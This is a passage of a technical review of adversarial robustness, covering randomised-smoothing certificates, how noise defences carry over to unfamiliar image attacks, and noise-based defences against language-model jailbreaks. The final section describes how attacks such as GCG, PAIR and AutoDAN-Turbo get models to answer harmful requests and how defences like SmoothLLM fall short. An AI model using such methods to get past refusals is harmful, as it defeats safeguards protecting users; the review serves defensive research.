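| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, since 3.2σ is 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

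Sun and colleagues stress their dual method's lead over Multiscale, which is six percentage points, or 15.6% in relative terms, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. But plain smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.5 beats the dual method at every tested radius up to 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1.5 on ImageNet. At a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, fixed noise with σ = 1.0 is better. The dual method does cover the whole range of radii with one system, and it has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 1.75 upwards, where fewer than one image in ten gets a certificate. It also takes longer, at 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 14.1. For a designer who knows which radius matters, a well-chosen fixed σ is simpler and, in these tests, usually better.

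### Why L-infinity is so much harder

An L2 certificate also covers L-infinity changes, but only much smaller ones. If every value of an image changes by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√d, where d is the number of values. An L2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of R/√d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.58/√3,072 ≈ 0.0105, or 2.7/255.

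A certificate for the usual budget of 8/255 needs an L2 radius of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the best method in the CIFAR-10 table certifies 8.8% of the images. The RobustBench record at 8/255 is 73.71%, but that figure is measured, not proven. Even at 2/255, which corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.435, Blum and colleagues certified only 62.6%. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so an L2 radius of 0.58 corresponds to a budget of 0.4/255, less than half of one step in colour value.

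Dividing by √d looks wasteful, and researchers hoped that some other noise would do better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed with a simple classifier why independent noise can't help much. This classifier adds up all the values in the image and compares the sum with a threshold. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because most of it cancels. An attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εd, and nothing cancels. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

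εd / (σ√d) = ε√d / σ

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a change of 8/255 moves the sum by seven standard deviations, enough to overturn almost any vote. A certificate based only on votes must hold even if f is this classifier. For large d, the sum is close to normally distributed whatever the shape of the noise, so changing the shape doesn't remove the factor of √d.

Blum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without assuming independent noise. For smoothing to work with every base classifier, the distribution of noisy copies must stay nearly the same after any shift the attacker may make. For L-infinity shifts, the variance of the noise must then grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the input values. They conclude that certifying an L2 radius and dividing by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*,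 extended this limit to schemes in which the noise varies from image to image, such as that of Sun and colleagues.

Other types of noise do help against L1 changes. Using uniform noise, Yang and colleagues certified 59% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 1.0, compared with 39% for Laplace noise, the earlier choice.

There is no comparable loss for L2 changes. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which presents a different method under almost the same name, quotes a bound on the L2 radius that works out to about 5σ for Gaussian noise in any dimension. The bound multiplies 5/√d by the typical length of the noise, which is σ√d, so the dimension d cancels.

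Higher resolution can increase the certified L2 radius. If an image shows the same thing with four times as many pixels, a network can average the noise over blocks of four pixels, which halves it. The network can then handle twice the σ, which doubles the L2 radius and leaves the L-infinity radius unchanged. When Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, certified L-infinity accuracy stayed about the same. The loss with dimension therefore applies at a fixed noise level, and it matters most when the extra pixels hold fine detail that stronger noise would hide.

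All these barriers apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues also estimate how fast the probabilities change around the image. A half-space has the steepest change possible for a given p_A. If the measured slope is gentler, f can't be the worst-case half-space, and the certified region grows. In theory, knowing every derivative would give the exact safe region. With the first derivative alone, the improvement on L2 certificates was small.

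Lyu and colleagues try to reduce the effective dimension instead. A first noisy look at the image produces a mask that dims the irrelevant parts, where an L-infinity attacker then has less influence. This allows weaker noise for the second look, which makes the prediction. If the two looks have noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, they count together as a single look with

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

so the second look doesn't reduce the certified radius if the designer chooses σ₁ and σ₂ to match the original σ. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to 1.6 points, which is real progress but far from closing the gap.

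### What the certificate leaves out

A certified radius guarantees that the label won't change within that distance, but the label may still be wrong. A classifier that calls every image a cat gets the maximum radius of 3.8σ for every image. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but a system in use has no correct labels to check against, and a large radius for a particular image is no evidence that its label is correct.

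L2 certificates also guarantee little against large changes confined to a small area. Turning one black pixel white in all three colour channels is a change with an L2 length of √3, or 1.73, about three times the radius in the example. If a sticker does the same to a 5 by 5 pixel block, the change has a length of 8.7, far beyond any radius in the tables.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, while a real system counts votes from a limited number of noisy copies. Near the edge of the certified region, the correct class may win the ideal vote only narrowly. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the prediction algorithm abstain when the top class isn't clearly ahead, so that it returns a different label from the ideal vote at most 0.1% of the time. It abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

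An attacker can make the algorithm abstain much more often. In the example with a radius of 0.58, a change of length 0.5 can reduce the share of "cat" votes to 63%. With 100 copies, the algorithm needs at least 67 votes for one of two classes before it answers, so it would abstain nearly four times out of five. The certificate still holds when the algorithm abstains, because it hasn't given a wrong label. A content filter or a ballot scanner would need a separate rule for abstentions, such as sending the image to a person.

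## How far does protection carry to attacks the defence was not tuned against?

Designers usually choose a defence's settings, such as its noise level, by measuring accuracy under one particular attack. A real attacker may use something else, and the new attack can be unfamiliar in four ways:

- It searches the same set of changes with another algorithm, such as Square instead of PGD.
- It has a larger budget, such as 16/255 instead of 8/255.
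- It stays within a budget in another norm, such as L1 instead of L-infinity.
- It makes another kind of change, such as a sticker, a rotation or blur.

If a defence fails against another algorithm, the first test was wrong because it missed errors within the claimed budget. In the other three cases, the original claim may be true but too narrow. RobustBench tests only the first case, since Croce and colleagues chose threat models that match those used to train the submitted networks.

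### Noise shaped like an attack

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, by Robin Preble and colleagues, gives the most direct test of whether a noise defence carries over to other attacks. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a six-layer network. They attacked the training images with ART and recorded how far each second-layer activation moved. From these shifts they computed a covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation moves and which ones move together. They then froze the first two layers and retrained the rest on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with that covariance to the second layer's activations.

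If an attack always moves two activations up or down together, noise with the full covariance matrix does the same. If the designer keeps only the matrix's diagonal, each activation still gets the right amount of noise, but the noise pushes the two apart as often as it moves them together. Identity noise, the simplest version, gives every activation the same amount. Preble and colleagues scaled all three types of noise to the same average variance.

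These are the mean accuracies over ten runs at an L-infinity budget of 0.16, or about 41/255. AutoPGD is ART's name for APGD:

| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

(The running text of the paper gives 55% for full covariance under AutoPGD at almost the same budget. That figure matches the results for a budget of 0.10, so the table is more likely to be right.)

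The noise in this table was derived from the same attack used in the test, at the same strength. Preble and colleagues also tested noise derived from one attack against the other attacks. Noise covariances from AutoPGD, PGD and FGSM were almost interchangeable. Noise derived from Square worked about as well against weak gradient attacks but clearly worse against strong ones.

A covariance recorded from images with plain Gaussian noise did about as well as one recorded from attacks. Under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, it gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the covariance recorded from AutoPGD. At a budget of 0.18, it gave 33%, compared with 25%. So the designer may not need an attack to tune the defence. The useful information may be which directions in the layer respond most to small changes in the pixels.

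For natural changes to images, by contrast, most of the gain depended on deriving the noise from the same change that appeared in the test. Noise derived from motion blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 30% to 64%, and noise derived from rotations raised accuracy on rotated images from 28% to 63%. The best noise level differed too. An average variance of 2.0 did better than 0.5 against AutoPGD at 0.10 (55% accuracy versus 45%) but worse on moderate motion blur (64% versus 70%). A designer would therefore need to know which attacks or natural changes to expect before choosing the shape or strength of the noise.

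All the results under attack depend on how the attacks handled the noise. Preble and colleagues specify only the budget for each ART attack and never mention averaging over noise draws (EOT). They also don't make clear whether they built the test images on the noisy network or the original one. If they used the original, the test was a transfer attack, and if they used the noisy network without EOT, each attack step relied on a single noise draw. Either way, the true robustness could be much lower than reported. The usual signs of gradient masking are absent, since PGD does more damage than FGSM and Square does the least, but parametric noise injection also passed those checks. Full-covariance noise may beat identity noise partly because it disturbs the attack's gradients more.

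Ordinary adversarial training did better than full-covariance noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at 0.10 compared with 57%. The adversarially trained network draws no noise, so an attack that averages over noise draws is also less likely to reduce its accuracy.

### Why three gradient attacks count for little more than one

Preble and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations share a common structure. AutoPGD, PGD and FGSM do so almost by design, because all three follow the sign of the loss gradient and stay within the same L-infinity budget.

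On the linear cat classifier introduced at the beginning, FGSM moves every input by the full budget. PGD starts at a random point, but each step moves every input in the same direction as FGSM until the projection stops it at the edge of the budget. PGD and APGD therefore end at exactly the same image as FGSM. In a real network, the signs of the slopes change along the way, so the three images differ, but the attacks start from the same slopes and their images often overlap heavily.

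Statistics offers a rough way to count such evidence. If n test results all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For three attacks with a correlation of 0.9, this is 3/2.8, or 1.07. Adding Square helps more because it uses no gradients, but it still searches the same L-infinity region. The experiment therefore says something about other algorithms and larger budgets, and nothing about L1, L2 or stickers.

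### Why one norm can work against another

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes a simple cat-versus-dog task on which no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 changes. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 for most cats and −1 for most dogs, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +η for cats and −η for dogs, where η is tiny.

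Suppose that the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and that there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02. For a cat, the weak features add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so their sum is a good guide to the class. The attacker may use either an L-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.04, or an L1 budget of 2:

| Classifier uses | No attack | L-infinity, 0.04 | L1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
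| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The L-infinity attacker can shift the sum by 400, compared with 2 for the L1 attacker, but it can hardly move the strong feature, which the L1 attacker can flip.

A better classifier can't avoid this. The L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of every cat, so that it looks like a dog's while the weak features still look like a cat's. The L-infinity attacker can instead add 2η to every weak feature of every dog. The altered dogs then have exactly the same distribution as the altered cats, so any classifier's error rates on the two groups add up to at least 100%. The same holds with cats and dogs exchanged. Averaged over both attacks, the error rate is at least 50%, no better than always answering "cat".

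Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for L-infinity changes and rotations. A rotation or shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones, so a classifier that resists it must rely on the weak features, which an L-infinity attacker controls.

Real images are not this task, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 show a similar conflict. The L-infinity budget here is 4/255, the L1 budget is about 7.8, and the spatial attacker may rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Some entries follow from the published averages:

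| Trained on | Second kind of change | Accuracy, L-infinity | Accuracy, second kind | Accuracy, worse of the two per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 | 71.0% | about 19% | 16.4% |
| L1 | L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L-infinity | Rotation and shift | 71.0% | about 9% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift | Rotation and shift | 0.0% | about 83% | 0.0% |

Training on L1 changes gave a good deal of robustness to L-infinity changes, but training on L-infinity changes did little against L1 changes. It did almost nothing against rotations, on which an ordinary network already scored 5.9%.

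Training on the worse of two attacks for each image raised the last column to 61.1% for L-infinity and L1, and to 65.7% for L-infinity and rotations. Without any conflict, the best possible values would have been 66.2% and 71.0%. These networks classified all their attacked training images correctly, so they may have been memorising images because they lacked features that resist both attacks.

An attacker can also mix two changes, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. For a linear classifier and two norms, the mixture is no stronger than the better of the two changes alone. If the full budgets would lower the score by D₁ and D₂, the mixture lowers it by at most βD₁ + (1 − β)D₂, which never exceeds the larger of D₁ and D₂. Rotations don't simply add to the score in this way, and mixing them with L-infinity changes cut the 65.7% to 56.0%. A network that resists each change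 separately may therefore still fail against a combination.

Tests on handwritten digits showed that a gradient attack alone is not enough to confirm that a defence carries over to a new norm. A network trained on L-infinity attacks had learned the thresholding that Ford and colleagues describe, so a pixel below the threshold had no effect on the output and no gradient. L1 and L2 attacks can change a few pixels enough to cross the threshold, but a gradient attack cannot detect that this would help. The network therefore looked robust in the new norms until attacks without gradients broke it. Even a network trained on gradient attacks in all three norms masked its gradients and kept only about 50% accuracy.

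### Newer results for several norms

Researchers now usually report union accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every norm tested. *S2O* (2026) points out that this can't exceed the lowest accuracy for any single norm. Its method adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights, and it reports the best union accuracy at two sets of budgets, the larger being 8/255 in L-infinity, 1.5 in L2 and 12 in L1.

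Union accuracy remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to one of several specialised networks and reaches 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it reaches 39.65%, about two points above the next best. These networks were trained against all three norms, so the results don't measure protection against a norm not used in training.

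A column headed "Union" may contain a different measure. For one ResNet-18, *Generalist++* (2025) lists 46.24% under L-infinity AutoAttack, 65.09% under L2 AutoAttack and a union of 55.67%, which is the average of the two scores. The true union accuracy can't be higher than 46.24%, the lower of the two scores.

A similar confusion affects a figure in Talluri (2026), which applies the *AUTO-ART* testing framework to ten RobustBench models. The abstract reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in the results section. There, 23.5 points is the average drop from a model's L-infinity accuracy to its accuracy in the worst norm. The real drop could be larger, because the framework used only one L1 attack. Its direction agrees with Tramèr and Boneh, but its size depends on the perturbation budgets, because there is no natural way to equate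 an L-infinity change of 8/255 with an L1 change of 10.

### Attacks that no norm describes

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked them with changes they had not been trained on. They used L1 changes and elastic warping, and built four new attacks that optimise fog, snow, striped patterns and the coefficients of a JPEG file.

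Their score divides a network's accuracy, summed over six strengths of an attack, by the accuracy of networks trained on that very attack, and multiplies by 100. A score of 100 therefore means that the defence does as well as if its designers had known what was coming. The last column averages the six unfamiliar attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
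| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some protection carries over, but raising the L-infinity training budget beyond a moderate level makes a network more vulnerable to all other attacks. Lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because a network with stronger L2 training and only 68.3% clean accuracy still scored 50.5.

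The strength of the test attack also matters. A network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist weak elastic warping, but its accuracy collapsed when Kang and colleagues made the warping stronger. Testing only with weak warping would have suggested that the protection carried over.

In a later version under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and picked eight for the main score. They recommend L2 training as the better starting point for unfamiliar attacks. A breakdown of their ResNet-50 results on ImageNet makes that advice look less secure:

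| Training | All eight attacks | JPEG attack | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| L2, 5 | 13.9% | 39.7% | 10.2% |

L2 training leads only because it does better against the JPEG attack. Against the other seven attacks, the two kinds of training perform the same, and models trained either way misclassify nine images in ten.

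A network can score relatively well on unfamiliar attacks without being robust to attacks bounded in a norm. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 4/255 but 19.2% on the eight unfamiliar attacks. DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabelled images, scored highest at 27.7%. These scores are partly due to both networks being much larger and more accurate than a ResNet-50.

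Robustness to common corruptions is a poor guide to robustness against unfamiliar attacks. Gaussian augmentation helped with many common corruptions in earlier experiments, but nobody optimises those corruptions against the network. Kaufmann and colleagues found that results on ImageNet-C correlate with results on random versions of their attacks, while the optimised versions behave more like norm-bounded attacks. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and a related augmentation, DeepAugment, scored 1.8%, compared with 1.0% for ordinary training. Augmentation helped more when added to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures, to L-infinity training at 4/255 raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1%.

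One method Kaufmann and colleagues tested, the Meta Noise Generator, is a small network that learns to produce training noise meant to protect against several norms at once. They report 51.1% accuracy on the unfamiliar attacks with this method, compared with 21.4% for the best norm-trained network. But another of their tables gives 45.8% for an L2-trained network with the same design and dataset. If that is the right comparison, the gain is about 5 points, not 30.

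### The average and the worst case

The same learned-noise method leads the average ranking in *MultiRobustBench* (2023). Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks include colour shifts, warping and changes limited by how similar the altered picture looks to the original. Like Kang and colleagues, they divide each accuracy by that of a network trained on that attack.

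The best average score was 67.76, for a network trained on three norms with extra data. Without the extra data, the same method scored 63.54, below the 65.44 of a network trained only on L2 changes with a million extra synthetic images. For the worst of the 180 combinations, the best score was 3.30. A program that gives every image the same label would score at least 10 on that measure, because it is right on one image in ten whatever the attacker does.

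This worst-case score is harsh because a single combination decides it, but the weakness extends beyond one extreme setting. Attacks that move pixels instead of recolouring them were generally the hardest, and no network scored above 38.48 on average against elastic warping. In further experiments, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst score, because accuracy fell against elastic warping and improved against the other attacks. Larger networks were often no better than small ones against unfamiliar attacks, although size usually helps against the attack used in training.

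Like RobustBench, Dai and colleagues accept only deterministic networks, so none of these results covers a defence that uses random noise at prediction time. No comparable benchmark exists for such defences.

### Stickers and noise

A printed patch changes a small area of an image by a large amount, which is nearly the opposite of faint noise spread over the whole image. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested whether a detector can recognise patches it was not trained on. The detector feeds features from a trained network into a simple classifier, which decides whether the image contains an adversarial patch.

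The best detector was about 99% accurate at distinguishing patched images from clean ones when tested on patches it had trained on. When detectors were trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best one, built on a vision transformer, averaged 79.9% accuracy on one dataset and 76.9% on the other. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and patched images.

Kumar and Agarwal's study gives no sign that training with noise helps against unseen patches, but it doesn't show that it does harm either. They report that accuracy went from 85.26% to 79.81% when they added random noise during training, and conclude that noise does not help. Rounded, however, these are the same figures they list for their standard detector on unseen patches without noise (85%) and with noise in the test images (80%), so the drop may come from noisier test images and not from noisier training.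 The study lacks a comparison of two detectors, one trained with noise and one without, on the same images. It also concerns a detector, and a classifier trained on noise might behave differently.

Noise can further reduce an attacked classifier's accuracy if the classifier was not trained on noise. Patches alone reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, and patches with Gaussian noise reduced it to 19.7%. Kumar and Agarwal don't report accuracy with noise alone, so it is unknown how much of the larger drop is due to the patches.

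### Designing a held-out test

A fair test of carry-over needs attacks that played no part in building the defence. The following procedure combines the rules of Kang and colleagues with the lessons above:

1. List every attack and corruption that influenced the defence, including those used to pick the noise level. None of them counts as held out.
2. Choose new tests from all four groups (algorithm, budget, norm and kind of change). Keep some for development and the rest for a single final test. Kaufmann and colleagues do this by reserving eight attacks for the score and leaving the other eleven for tuning.
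3. Set the strengths with networks trained on each change. Start where such a network begins to lose accuracy, and stop when it falls below 25% or people can no longer recognise the picture.
4. Freeze all settings. Choosing a new noise level for each test would turn it back into a tuned one.
5. Average over the noise in every attack, and include an attack without gradients in each new norm.
6. Run the same tests on an undefended network, and on the defended one with its noise switched off.

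Carry-over can then be measured as

(N − U) / (T − U)

where N is the accuracy of the noise defence, U that of the undefended network, and T that of a network trained on the change in question. It is 0% if the defence adds nothing and 100% if it does as well as training for that change. Subtracting U matters for mild changes such as blur, where even an undefended network does well.

Here are invented results for a noise defence tuned on PGD at 8/255, with 1,000 test images:

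| Test | Undefended | Noise defence | Trained on this change | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 (tuned) | 0% | 48% | 50% | 96% |
| APGD with averaged gradients, 8/255 | 0% | 36% | 48% | 75% |
| The same attack, 16/255 | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| L2 | 0% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| L1 | 0% | 12% | 60% | 20% |
| Rotation and shift | 5% | 9% | 85% | 5% |
| Sticker | 20% | 23% | 70% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 70% | 73% | 85% | 20% |

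The second row corrects the first, so the figure to use at 8/255 is 36%. The defence helps at larger budgets and in L2 but does little against L1. Its three-point gain against stickers could be chance, because the difference between two such accuracies has a sampling error of nearly two points. If an attacker can use any of these changes, accuracy is at most 9%, the lowest figure in the third column, and probably lower.

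The average carry-over of the seven held-out rows is 31%. Adding three more single-draw gradient attacks at 8/255, each with 96% carry-over, would raise the average to 50% without any change to the defence. To prevent this, the tester should count only the worst result per image among attacks with the same budget and norm, average the results within each of the four groups, and then average the four group scores. The score is then 40%, with or without the three extra attacks.

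## Does noise protect language models?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. The attack that worries them most is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer such a request anyway. Several defences against jailbreaks are based on the noise methods used for images, but use random typing errors instead of random pixel values.

### Why text is different

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. A token can't change by a small amount the way a pixel value can rise by 1/255, so Gaussian noise is ill-defined for tokens, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. A defender must instead change characters or words at random, or add noise to the embeddings.

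No norm measures whether two prompts mean the same thing. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" adds only two characters but reverses a question's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. Jailbreak tests therefore usually set no perturbation budget. They report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

Someone or something also has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, list the usual judges: a search for a telltale opening phrase, a second language model, a trained classifier, or people. Judges can disagree widely. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, reran 100 published attack prompts on Llama 2 and counted 69 successes, while the published records list 90. Part of the gap may come from their limit of 150 tokens per answer. When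 noise badly garbles a prompt, the model often replies that the question makes no sense, and Robey and colleagues found that several judges count this harmless reply as a jailbreak.

### Testing toolkits

TextAttack, a toolkit for text classifiers, is the closest equivalent to the image libraries. The tester chooses a goal (such as changing the label of a film review), a type of edit (such as swapping words for synonyms), constraints meant to preserve the meaning, and a search method. The constraints serve the same purpose as the perturbation budget, but less reliably, because a synonym can change what a sentence means.

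Three well-known toolkits test chat models. NVIDIA's garak is a security scanner that sends large collections of mostly prepared prompts and checks the answers with automatic detectors. Microsoft's PyRIT can also run whole conversations, in which one model writes the next message and another scores the reply. HarmBench, from the Center for AI Safety and others, combines a fixed list of harmful requests with automated attacks and a model trained to judge the answers, so researchers can compare models and defences under the same conditions.

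A fixed prompt is the same for every model. A model may pass a test made of fixed prompts because its developers trained it on similar ones, or because a defence happens to disturb those particular prompts. An optimising attack uses the target model's gradients or answers to improve the prompt. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of odd characters to append to a request. Robey and colleagues count about 256,000 queries for each string. If a fixed set of prompts finds no failures, that is weak evidence of robustness, about as weak as an image defence's success against adversarial examples made for an undefended network.

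### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM, the defence of Robey and colleagues, applies the idea of randomised smoothing to prompts:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change q% of the characters in each at random.
2. Let the model answer every copy, and let a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not.
3. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

The defence relies on GCG's strings being brittle. To derive a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume an attack is "k-unstable", meaning it fails whenever k or more characters of the added string change.

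In their Llama 2 tests, prompts averaged 168 characters, of which the attacker's string made up 95. At q = 5%, the defence replaces 8 characters, and on average 4.5 of them fall in that string. If k is 5, a single copy therefore has a probability α of about 50% of being safe. With ten copies, the result is safe if at least five of the answers are:

P(safe) = Σ C(10, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)¹⁰⁻ᵗ, summed from t = 5 to 10

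where C(10, t) is the number of ways to pick t copies out of ten. For α = 50%, this gives 62%. Other values of k and q give:

| Changes that break the attack, k | Characters replaced, q | One copy is safe | Vote over ten is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 62% |
| 5 | 10% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 5% | 0.8% | nearly 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 78% | 99% |

The vote strengthens a defence that usually works and weakens one that usually fails. The guarantee is also much weaker than the one for images. Randomised smoothing covers every change within a radius, while this calculation assumes that the attack is fragile. An attacker may find a sturdier prompt, which has a larger k, and the theorem puts no limit on k.

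Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, an open chat model, and found that attack success declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. Their fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters is

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This is 5.8% after five changes and 4.4% after six, and it never falls below 1.3%. They therefore allow an attack to survive k or more changes with a probability of up to ε, and recalculate the vote. This is more realistic, but they define ε for a single attack string and estimate it by averaging over many. An average of 5% could include one string in twenty that nearly always survives, which voting would not stop.

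### What later tests found

In the original tests, SmoothLLM with more than six copies and randomly replaced characters cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of GCG on a differentiable stand-in for the defence, but this version did no better than the ordinary attack.

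Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, tested SmoothLLM again as a rival to their own method. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several strategies. Each cell gives the figure without the defence and then with it, except in the fourth column, which has only the defended figure:

| Model | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | PAIR, adapted to the defence | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Instructions followed |
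|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 8.6% | 98% → 52% | 60% | 80% → 52% | 38.1% → 19.8% |
| Llama 2 | 49.4% → 0.8% | 12% → 6% | 8% | 31% → 24% | 36.6% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 12.0% | 32% → 24% | 28% | 60% → 53% | 61.6% → 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 34% | 40% | 64% → 56% | 63.2% → 44.0% |

Noise protects the two older open models well against odd strings. It gives modest protection against attacks written in ordinary language, which still make sense with a few typing errors. The three open models also lost about half of their ability to follow instructions.

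The original problem has largely gone on a newer model. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tried nine attacks on Llama 3.1 with 50 harmful requests each, and GCG failed every time, even without a defence. SmoothLLM lowered the average success rate of the nine attacks from 34% to 20%. Success rates fell from about 40% to 6% for two attacks, but only from 62% to 60% for one that hides requests in computer code. Having a language model paraphrase the prompt lowered the average to 0.67%, but the model then refused a third of harmless requests. With SmoothLLM, responses also took four times as long on Llama 3.1 and eleven times as long on Qwen3.5-4B, where the average rose from 72 to 825 seconds.

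Robey and colleagues had suggested avoiding the loss of usefulness by using the altered copies only for the vote and then answering the original prompt. On an instruction-following test, this restored the undefended model's performance. But their written rule seems to contain a mistake. It answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, which can happen because the noise made an attack fail, and that attack is still intact in the original prompt. They measured about the same robustness as before, so their code presumably does the reverse and answers the original prompt only if the model was willing to answer the altered copies.

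Lin and colleagues instead repair each altered copy before the model sees it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, much as a diffusion model cleans a noisy image before classification. Their best version cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna to 20%, or 22% when the attack was adapted to the defence, and instruction-following fell only from 38.1% to 36.7%. The "guarantee" in the title is much weaker than it sounds, because it depends on how often the model refuses individual copies, and the theorem does not ensure that rate under a new attack. For a 95% chance of refusal with ten copies, their formula requires the model to refuse each copy with a probability of at least 0.89. (They call the bound tight, but the exact vote formula requires only 0.70.)

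### Noise in the embeddings

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) objected early on that random typing errors can destroy a prompt's meaning. Hase and colleagues add noise to the embeddings instead, hoping to disrupt the attack while preserving more of the meaning. Their method, RESTA, makes ten noisy copies of the user's part of the input and leaves the operator's instructions unchanged. The model predicts the next token for each copy, and the most common prediction is added to all of them. After 20 tokens the noise stops, and the model finishes the answer using the original prompt. This saves computation and relies on the fact that answers that begin as refusals tend to remain refusals.

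The experiments used several kinds of noise. Gaussian noise changes every number in an embedding independently. "Hard directional" noise changes only the embedding's length and preserves its direction, in case the direction carries the meaning. The σ values of the two kinds are not comparable. An embedding in Vicuna-13B has 5,120 numbers, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.04 has a length of about 2.9, while directional noise with σ = 1.0 typically has a length of about 1.

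The table gives results for directional noise on Vicuna-13B. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to a reference set, and IFEval measures how often the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit:

| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
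| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | not listed | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
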